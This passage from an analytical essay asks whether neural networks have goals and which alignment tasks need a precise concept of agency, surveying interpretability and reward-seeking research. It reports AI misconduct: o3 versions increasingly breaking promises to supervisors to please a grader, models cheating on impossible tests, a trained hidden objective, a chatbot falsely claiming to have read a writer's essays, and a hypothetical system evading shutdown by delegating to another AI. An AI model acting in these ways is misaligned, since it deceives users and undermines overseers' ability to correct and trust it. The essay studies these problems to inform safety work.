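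However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.02 and 0.06. Incoherence triples from 25 to 75 per cent, although the large model is more consistent and makes a fifth as much error. So the study doesn't show that capable models are moving away from the ideal. It is better evidence about the mistakes that remain. If those came mainly from steady pursuit of a wrong goal, they should appear as bias, but they often appear as variance.

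The two studies are compatible, because a model could rank events consistently in a questionnaire and still make erratic mistakes in a long task.

### What training spreads

A theory of training might explain which of these trends to expect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive one from first principles and arrive at an equation that George Price published in evolutionary biology in 1970. A trait is anything about a model's answers that someone can score. Each training step makes some answers more likely and others less, and an answer's weight is its new probability divided by its old one. Then

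change in the trait's average = covariance of weight and trait score + weighted average change in the scores themselves

The last term is zero for traits you can read off an answer, because an answer's score on such a trait doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers follow the user's hint, and a training step makes those answers 1.1 times as likely on average. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.04, so 44 per cent of answers will follow the hint after the step.

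Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, and the training rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the researchers gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong hints, and the equation closely matched the change.

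Training for correct answers had therefore made the model more likely to trust hints. The equation has no term that favours consistency itself. Consistency spreads only if it is correlated with reward in the training tasks and some of the model's answers already show it, because otherwise there is nothing to select. The equation also doesn't require a definition of agency, much as the formula for gene frequencies doesn't require a definition of species.

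Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar aim. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several models and training pipelines. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts on that.

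This is the best argument from training for something like convergence, since one general strategy would replace many local habits. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen in a toy model. Suppose practice at a local skill helps only in its own environment, while a tenth of the practice at reward-seeking carries over to every other environment. With 11 environments, reward-seeking gets 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 units of practice in each for every unit that a local skill gets. With 101 environments, it gets 11. In the essay's simulations, even a strategy that was initially very rare could take over if the training was varied enough, and the variety required grew as a power of that initial rarity.

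The toy model assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other. The essay describes these assumptions as unrealistic. A commenter adds that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so being widely useful doesn't make a strategy reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore produce broad skills without one overall goal.

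The evidence so far is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, after teaching each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training by reward, and did not find the effect. So more training by reward doesn't always lead to reward-seeking, and nobody yet knows which difference between the two models explains the results.

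### Ideal agents and limited ones

*Physics of RL* expresses the larger hope that most details of training don't affect the result, and that a handful of large-scale quantities determine it, as physicists have found in many other systems. The paper suggests that if alignment can ever become an exact science, this will be the reason.

Commenters on *We are confused about agency* dispute whether to expect the same for agents. One thinks expected utility theory has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory can be found, as the physics of space and time did before Einstein. The essay's author answers that the theory works quite well for ideal agents, and that limited ones may just be complicated, with different models for different aspects of their behaviour. Another commenter says that a new theory usually contains the old one as a special case, so a theory of agents with limited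 computing power should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limit rises. The author agrees that a clean theory would have to do this, but points out that this doesn't show that one exists. The commenter replies that the argument was never meant as a proof, and that their disagreement is about what to expect beforehand.

The author is right about the logic, and gases show how little a limit can settle about cases short of it. Every gas gets closer to the ideal gas law as it gets thinner. At room temperature and ten times atmospheric pressure, nitrogen takes up about 0.2 per cent less space than the law predicts, and carbon dioxide about 5 per cent less. The law is exact in the limit and the same for every gas, but away from the limit each gas needs its own correction. The other side can fairly reply that all these corrections have the same mathematical form and that physicists can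 calculate them from the forces between molecules, but nobody has a formula like that for agents.

An exact limit is useful for systems far from that limit if you know how fast the error shrinks. Richens and colleagues' theorem tells you this for world models, since it gives an error for a given failure rate and depth. There is no equivalent for goals, so if 1 per cent of a model's preferences form cycles, nobody can calculate how far its behaviour in a new situation will be from maximizing the utility function that fits the other 99 per cent.

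Knowing what an ideal agent is may not make a real system easier to understand. *We are confused about agency* notes that even agents built from theory, such as approximations to AIXI, tend to become opaque as they run and are usually less practical than the hackier systems that machine learning produces.

The cheese shopper's limit also isn't unique, because she can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences. If she decides that she prefers cheddar to gouda, cheddar becomes her favourite. Reversing her preference between cheddar and brie makes brie her favourite, and reversing the one between brie and gouda makes gouda her favourite. All three changes protect her from the dealer equally well, so even if you proved that she will become consistent, you wouldn't know which cheese she will end up wanting.

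## Whether neural networks have goals

Consistency doesn't settle what goals a system has, so someone has to examine the system itself. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, but they still disagree about whether it contains a goal.

### Drop the word, shrink it or keep it

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a poor theory of behaviour, because it had hardly improved since ancient Greece and explained little about sleep, memory or mental illness. He expected neuroscience to replace it, much as modern chemistry replaced the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. This view is called eliminativism. An eliminativist about neural networks would expect a mature science of them not to mention goals.

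When deflationists say that a network has the goal of reaching cheese, they mean only that it tends to reach cheese from many starting points. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended a view like this in a 2024 essay against "goal realism", the idea that a goal is something inside a system, separate from its behaviour and responsible for it. They were answering an argument that trained AI systems will probably scheme against their developers, because far more possible goals would lead a system to fake good behaviour than to behave well sincerely. That argument depends on the idea that training picks one of many possible goals and puts it inside the system. If goals are only patterns of behaviour, training does not work this way, and counting possible goals gives no evidence about whether a system will scheme.

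Vindication is the view that some internal states play the role attributed to goals. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defends a version of it. He wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would use an AI system's inner workings to list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that aims not to kill humans. The log would also need to record the system's attitude to each statement, since a system that represents a war might believe that one has started or want one to start.

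Chalmers accepts part of Churchland's complaint. He grants that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI, and he expects researchers to engineer better categories. But he thinks something close to goals will survive, because what AI systems do is hard to explain without them. He also allows that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, in a generalized sense that requires no mind. This avoids a long argument about consciousness, but if thermostats have goals in this sense, it is unsurprising that neural networks do too.

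*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* sets a more demanding standard. It counts an agent as mechanistically goal-directed if you can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. Two maze-solvers can behave identically even though one searches through routes and the other follows rules of thumb. The claim that neural networks have goals would therefore gain support if researchers found a fairly compact internal state that carried information about a target, guided the network's actions, and could be changed to make the network pursue something else just as competently.

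Deflation would gain support if goals predicted behaviour well but networks with the same apparent goal had nothing in common internally. Eliminativists need a rival set of categories that predicts behaviour better than goals do, so disorderly internals alone would not be enough. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a candidate from neuroscience, a study of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task. They take it to show that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If "progress" predicted behaviour better than "goal" in many kinds of system, Churchland would have a replacement for the concept of a goal.

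### From answers to goals

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can know that a chatbot has goals without looking inside it. They reason that ChatGPT answers questions, answering is an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out. They offer these steps as good evidence rather than definitions, so they don't think imaginary machines that answer without understanding refute their argument. In the same way, we can reasonably suspect someone standing over a corpse with a knife, even though he could be innocent.

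Cappelen and Dever also explain where a chatbot's goals might come from. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped it, and a juicer has its function because somebody designed it to squeeze oranges. Neither explanation quite fits ChatGPT, but training resembles natural selection in that it keeps network settings that score well and discards those that don't. Cappelen and Dever argue that it would be human-centred to accept that evolution can create aims but deny that training can. However, a training history can fit several aims. For example, the training of the mouse whose cheese was always yellow fits both seeking cheese and seeking yellow things.

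Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree with Cappelen and Dever that chatbots produce real sentences, which can be true or false. But they argue that this doesn't require a mind or any intentions, because the social conventions of a language give its sentences their meaning. Their main example is a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It told her it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had never written, although it hadn't retrieved any of the essays.

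Stone and Stojnić write about meaning, not goals, but if they are right, a sensible answer is much weaker evidence of an intention. Cappelen and Dever reply to this kind of objection that ChatGPT's correct answers would be an unexplained fluke if there were no knowledge behind them. That isn't convincing, because training on mostly true text would also explain the correct answers. Cappelen and Dever also asked the chatbot Claude what it wants, and its list included understanding its users and correcting its mistakes. Guinzburg's conversation is a good reason not to put much weight on that list.

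Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a neural network would settle whether it has goals. If a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show you were thinking about Argentina. This is a good reason not to label internal states by what they look like or when they occur, but the objection is weaker if researchers change a state and the behaviour then changes as they would expect from the label.

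### Cheese that isn't there

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

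They took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and tried to predict which one the network would take. Guessing "cheese" every time was right in 71.4 per cent of mazes. A formula based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, was right in 82.4 per cent. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it.

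About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers mark the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

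They then set just one of 32,768 numbers to a large positive value. The network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work for every location, and it worked less well for locations further from the network's usual path to the corner. Changing all 11 channels helped slightly. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other cheese-seeking machinery that they didn't find.

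This is strong evidence that the network keeps an internal record of where the cheese is and uses it to choose moves. Mini and colleagues call the record a goal representation, but in Chalmers's terms it looks more like a belief than a desire. A mouse that is mistaken about where the cheese is will go to the wrong place, but it still wants cheese. To change the network's goal, you would have to leave the record alone and make the network avoid cheese or look for something else.

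Chalmers explains why a neural network's goals are harder to detect than its beliefs. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train to identify what a network's activity represents. They can train a probe for beliefs about a board game by checking its output against the real board. They can't train a probe for goals this way, because nobody has a list of the network's real goals.

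A deflationist could also point out that the network's goal depends on the maze. Saying that the network wants the cheese when the cheese is near, and the corner otherwise, is close to listing its tendencies. But people's desires also depend on their surroundings. Someone walking past a bakery may want something they didn't want a minute earlier, and we don't usually conclude that they have no desires.

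### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game through reward alone, with no built-in model of how the boxes move. They asked whether it had learned to plan. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

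Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's activity for one square of the grid, whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves that such simple probes couldn't get from the position. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle the network first formed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. In another it changed which target it planned to push a box to. By altering the activity, the researchers could also steer the network into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen.

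Another group has studied similar networks in more detail. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found plans that predicted a network's moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it more time to compute before it had to commit to a plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how the network plans. Certain channels each stand for a direction, and a high number at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network's connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and put negative numbers at obstacles.

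These results are good evidence that networks can have something like intentions, which Chalmers counts as attitudes alongside beliefs and desires. They also show a network doing much of what the search-based definition of an optimizer requires. It is less clear where the network represents its objective. The targets are marked on the board it sees, and its connections make it build paths back from them. A deflationist can say that wanting the boxes on the targets is just having such connections. To answer the deflationist, someone would need to find a part of the network they could change to make it plan equally well for a different result, such as getting every box into a corner.

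### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals from a network's weights without running the network, but failed. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of random points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then used a probe to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. Once there were enough networks for a fair test, neither a linear probe nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. They concede that the choice of probe might also explain the failure.

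The result doesn't generalise far. The networks were linear, so however many layers they had, they could only multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add up the results. They sorted points, took no actions, and had no plans or record of anything to find, so "goal" here means only the task they were trained on.

Goals are also hard to find in a network's raw weights, because networks with different weights can do the same thing. If a network has two layers with weights of 2 and 3, it multiplies its input by 6. So does a network with weights of 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. A probe given the separate weights has to learn that these networks are equivalent, though multiplying the weights together would show it immediately. The problem is worse in larger networks, because you can rearrange ten units in a hidden layer in about 3.6 million ways without changing what the network does. The maze and Sokoban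 researchers avoided this problem by recording activity while their networks ran.

Rajcic and Søgaard's general point is more convincing than their experiment. Two networks could pursue cheese through quite different mechanisms, so a detector that works on one might fail on the other. Mini and colleagues saw mostly similar behaviour in over a dozen other maze networks, but they identified the 11 channels in only one. If the others had nothing comparable, deflationists would have a strong case.

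### What the grader wants

You can also look for a goal by changing what a model believes and watching what it does. Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They found that later versions sided more with their grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training.

The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news stories and academic papers, because it might have recognised a test if they had told it in a prompt what its grader rewarded. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. None of the documents showed an AI acting on this information, so the model couldn't imitate one. The documents had to describe two authorities who disagreed, because a model that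 learns only what its grader rewards may infer that everyone else wants the same thing.

In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and some fictional EU laws changed comparatively little.

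These results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. But when the researchers tested it on three models that they had trained to please a known authority, the method usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, in a particular range of situations. This is a disposition, but it is more than a mere habit, such as a habit of breaking promises, because a habit would persist if those beliefs changed. We would also expect behaviour driven by a desire to change with beliefs. Someone who wants to catch a train and learns that it leaves from another platform goes to that platform.

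Whether to call this disposition a goal depends on which theory of mind you accept. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that on some theories, a system has desires if it has the right dispositions in thought and behaviour. Other theories also require its internal workings to resemble ours. The o3 experiment doesn't show which theory is right, but we don't need to know that to predict what o3 will do in another test of the same kind.

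The reason for a model's behaviour matters more for prediction when conditions change. Suppose a model learns that its scores will no longer affect its training. If it values the grader's approval for its own sake, it will probably keep seeking that approval. If it wanted approval only to avoid being modified, it has no reason to continue. If it had only learned a way of handling coding tasks, it might never have cared about graders outside those tasks. Any of these three models could have produced the figures of 87 and 9 per cent. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers the first two motives.

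Looking inside the network might help to separate these cases. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of graders in its model Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the model uses the representation. But as with the cheese, the representation could be part of a belief about what graders do rather than a desire to please them.

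### The network or the character

Chatbots also raise the question of whose goals these are. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. They used the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has usually chosen one, but a language model may be playing a character who has an object in mind without having chosen one itself. If you make the model generate its final answer several times, it can name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies.

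A model's goals may depend on the character it is playing. If you ask it to play the role of a chess champion, it will try to win, and if you ask it to play a father letting his daughter win, it will try to lose. Neither goal seems to belong to the network, which can switch between them in a sentence.

Sometimes the goal clearly belongs to a larger system that contains the network. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) discusses language agents, programs that store sentences recording their beliefs, desires and plans, and feed these to a language model when the agent needs to act. A stored sentence counts as a desire because of the role the program gives it. You could read such an agent's goal in a file, change it by editing the file, or replace the language model without changing the goal. This clearly vindicates attributing a goal to the agent, but it doesn't show whether the network itself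 has one.

Training can also make a role more permanent. To make their three test models, Højmark and colleagues instructed a model to act on behalf of an authority, such as its users. They kept the runs in which it did so, removed every mention of the instruction from its reasoning, and trained the model on the edited runs. It then tended to favour that authority without being told to. They suspect that this training produced surface patterns rather than deep preferences, but the result still suggests that there is no fixed line between a character's goals and a network's.

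One way to test whether a goal belongs to a neural network or to the character it is playing is to change the character and see whether the goal remains. If a model sided with its grader whether it was playing a helpful assistant, a pirate or a tax inspector, the goal would belong to the network as much as any goal could. In one o3 transcript, which the researchers picked for effect, the model reasons that "as ChatGPT" it must write code that would score well. That goal might belong only to the ChatGPT character. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to stop a model from lying to its supervisor, because giving the model a new character would help only if the goal belonged to the old one.

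## Which alignment tasks need an exact concept of agency

A developer who wants to stop a model from lying to its supervisor needs to know whether giving it a new character would help, but she may not need a general definition of a goal. Other alignment tasks require a more exact concept, and we can identify them by what they use the concept for.

### Keep, split, replace or drop

Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, which means assessing and redesigning a concept for a stated purpose instead of describing how people now use it. Carnap's explication is one version. Once you know the purpose, you can keep, split, replace or drop the concept. The result has to be exact only if the purpose requires it.

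Sally Haslanger gave the best-known example in *Gender and Race* (2000). She asked what people fighting injustice need a concept of gender for. She proposed that a woman is, roughly, someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that it takes as signs of a female role in reproduction. A female person whom nobody subordinates would then not count as a woman. Haslanger accepted this because she wanted the concept to identify an injustice that such a person doesn't suffer.

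Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that ChatGPT has goals. In *Fixing Language* (2018), Cappelen doubts that anyone controls what words mean. A word's meaning depends on its history, on how experts and other speakers use it, and on what the world around them contains. Nobody oversees all of these factors, so nobody can predict what a proposal to change a meaning will do, but Cappelen thinks we should keep trying.

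His doubt is a good reason not to expect much from campaigns to fix the meaning of "agent", since companies will keep applying the word to their products. It matters less to a safety team, which can state at the top of a test what "agent" means there, as lawyers do in contracts. Problems start when readers apply the result beyond that test. The philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin complains that papers in cognitive science often use a rich concept, such as working memory, in their introductions and then measure something much narrower. *“Dirty concepts” in AI alignment discourses*, a discussion of his talk, argues that alignment researchers do the same with "agency", and that they sometimes mean the reinforcement learning sense and sometimes one from biology or psychology. Gomez-Lavin would map the working definitions of such words rather than ban them. A commenter's easier suggestion is to use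 more words and say which implications of "agency" an argument relies on.

*Why do we care about agency for alignment* asks researchers to be specific about why they care about agency. Its author knows of no standard list of reasons. The paper calls wanting to determine "whether or not a given AI is a dangerous agent" a useful reason, but says it would be better to describe a situation, such as having an AI whose goals may not match ours and wanting to know what will happen if they don't. *Could you please clarify in which sense you use the word “agency”?* separates several senses of the word and says it is unclear how one of them, resourcefulness in the face of obstacles, bears directly on alignment. That depends on the task. Resourcefulness matters a lot when testing whether a system accepts shutdown, because a resourceful system may treat the off switch as another obstacle.

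### Three redesigns of agency

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel wanted a concept of agency that would help regulators match oversight to risk. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* they compare seven definitions from computer science and keep four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They rate each system's level on each property instead of classifying it as an agent or not. For autonomy they adapt the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 3 a system does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight.

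Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system with limited impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions and 3 if it acts on the physical world directly. Greater impact adds one or two points. A medical AI that has a substantial effect through the doctors it advises therefore scores 3, the same as a robot that can make only minor changes to physical objects. A model can score higher when someone gives it new tools, so a regulator has to assess the product as well as the model inside it.

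These levels are less exact than they look, because an evaluator still has to judge whether an effect is substantial. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment as a possible measure of how much a system's actions can influence what it later senses. They put the cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the levels exact, but those values are arbitrary.

Another option is to split agency into the capacities to have goals, understand the situation, plan, and carry out plans. People already divide these up. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes. A company has a goal in law but can't think, so its board plans for it. An AI system could keep a written goal in one program, plan in another, and act through a third, which would let a safety team inspect each part.

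It may be hard to build a strong planner that has no aims of its own, though, and its plans could be biased in ways that nobody wrote into the goal. Inspecting the parts may also be no substitute for testing the whole system. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe seven such capacities as a connected "functional kind", because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances.

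The most radical redesign is to keep many notions of agency and study how different fields came to have them. An economist can treat an ant colony as a market in which strong scent trails act like high prices. A biologist can treat it as one organism, and a cognitive scientist as a mind that stores its memories in the trails. If a firm run entirely by AI systems obeys the law and responds sensibly to prices, it may look aligned to an economist. Someone who studies cooperation may call it misaligned because its race with rival firms harms everyone, and a biologist may worry that a single shock could disable all its parts.

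Obeying the law, cooperating with rivals and surviving shocks are different requirements, and the firm meets one and fails the other two. You can determine this by writing the requirements down, without deciding what kind of agent the firm is. The comparison is still a useful warning that an expert in one field may forget to write down requirements that an expert in another would notice.

### Proving that every system in a class is safe

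Proving that every system in some class is safe requires more exactness than any other task, because the proof is incomplete if it's unclear whether some system belongs to the class. The proof needs exact definitions of the class and the safety property, and an exact description of the world in which the property is supposed to hold. If the class is "all agents", agency has to be defined exactly, and the definition has to include every dangerous system. For example, a theorem about systems that search for plans wouldn't cover a missile that steers by a formula.

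But the class can be much narrower. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models covers any policy that succeeds often enough at a stated set of goals, whether or not you would call it an agent. An engineer can check all 1,000 states of a controller to prove that it never opens two valves at once. Some narrowing is unavoidable anyway. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

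The safety property is often the harder part. "Never opens two valves at once" is easy to state, but the property for an AI that advises a government would have to be something like "causes no catastrophe". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs or other strong guarantees of safety. These need three things, none of which is a definition of agency: a model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

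### Building a system that isn't an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that might account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no lasting goals. People could use it for research, or to guard a more agentic system by estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high.

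This task depends on the concept of agency more directly than the others, because the builders have to show that agency is absent. They may not need to know exactly where it begins, just as a driver who never touches alcohol doesn't need to know how much drink makes someone drunk. The builders could give the system no memory between questions, no tools, and no training signal that depends on what people do with its answers. But they have to exclude the right things, because agency might also arise from something they left in.

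A system's answers can change the outcomes it predicts, which its builders could easily overlook. Suppose depositors ask the system whether a bank will fail this month. If the answer is 5 per cent, they leave their money where it is, and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If the answer is 95 per cent, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.95. If the answer is 50 per cent, some of them withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 0.5. All three answers are accurate, but under a common scoring rule (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) the first two average −0.20 and the third −0.69. Training on that score would favour answers that make the world easier to predict, although nobody gave the system that goal. The builders could instead score the system on what would have happened if nobody had read its answer, but they would need a way to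 work that out.

Users can also turn a question-answering system into an agent. A few lines of code could query the system for the action that would most probably raise sales, take that action and repeat. The question-answerer hasn't changed, but the combination pursues a goal. So any claim that the system isn't an agent has to specify how people may use it. There will be commercial pressure to relax the limits too. Chai and Railton point out that acting is a way of learning, because the results can contradict expectations, and that a system that never acts has to rely on others to run its experiments.

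### Accepting shutdown

Designers who rely on a theorem to show that a system will accept shutdown must state exactly what the system maximizes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the robot waits, and the owner knows the action's value and switches the robot off when that value is negative, the expected value is 8. A robot that maximizes only the owner's expected payoff will therefore not disable its off switch.

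The design fails when the owner makes too many mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot does better by ignoring an owner who is wrong more than a third of the time. This analysis requires an exact utility function only for a robot whose designers wrote one, not a definition of agency that covers bacteria and firms.

Trained networks don't come with a readable utility function, so developers have to test whether the networks shut down. That test needs an exact definition of "shutdown". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asks that such a system not manipulate its programmers, and that the programmers stay able to switch it off even if it builds other systems. Suppose a system stops when told to, but an hour earlier it emailed another company's AI to ask it to finish the job. Whether the system has accepted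 shutdown depends on whether the second AI counts as part of it. A developer can settle this with a rule, such as that every process the system started or instructed must stop too, but the rule can't cover everything the system has influenced, because the system influences its developer as well.

### Hidden goals and impossible tests

Auditors can find an unwanted goal without a definition of goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders rated highly, including some invented preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth failed, having been allowed only to talk to the model. Instead of a definition, a team needed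 only a specific suspicion and some idea of what behaviour would confirm it.

It is much harder to certify that a model has no unwanted goals, because that claim covers every possible goal. Since every behaviour fits some goal, auditors would need an exact account of which goals count. In practice they can say only that they looked for certain goals and didn't find them, which is useful if they publish which goals they looked for.

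Testing for a single fault, such as cheating on tasks, needs the least exact concept of agency. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the instructions. If the instructions call for an answer of 4 and the test accepts only 5, a model can pass only by going against the instructions. Researchers can therefore count every pass as cheating without deciding what the model wanted.

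If a model cheats on 1 per cent of such tasks, 300 of them have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it can recognise a test, running more of them won't help. The exact definition also covers only this one kind of cheating.

### Drawing a line in law

Legal thresholds have to be exact so that a company can know in advance whether a law applies to it, but they don't have to measure agency. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A developer with revenue of $499 million could sell a system that works unsupervised for weeks without having these duties, while one with $501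 million would have them even if its model only answered questions. The threshold is still sensible, because it covers companies that can afford to comply and probably have many users, and accountants already know how to check it.

Other laws use the amount of computation in training, which is equally exact but has become less useful. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assume that bigger pretraining runs produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. A rule that applied only to models above the threshold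 would miss them.

The table sets out what each task needs.

| Task | What has to be exact | Does it need an exact general concept of agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that every system in a class is safe | The class, the safety property and the model of the world | Only if the class is "all agents" |
| Building a non-agentic system | The features excluded and the permitted uses | Not the borderline, but the builders must know which features matter |
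| Designing a system that accepts shutdown | What must stop and what counts as interference, plus a utility function if the design rests on a theorem | No |
| Auditing a model for unwanted goals | Each suspected goal and the behaviour it predicts | Only to certify that no unwanted goals remain |
| Testing for one fault | The rule for counting it | No |
| Writing legal thresholds | A quantity that companies and courts can check | No |

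### A speed limit measured in perplexity

An exact stand-in can mislead people once they have a reason to game it, as a dispute in late 2026 shows. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure of AI capability based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.4 scores 0.92, and one that always gives it 0.5 scores 0.69.

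Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

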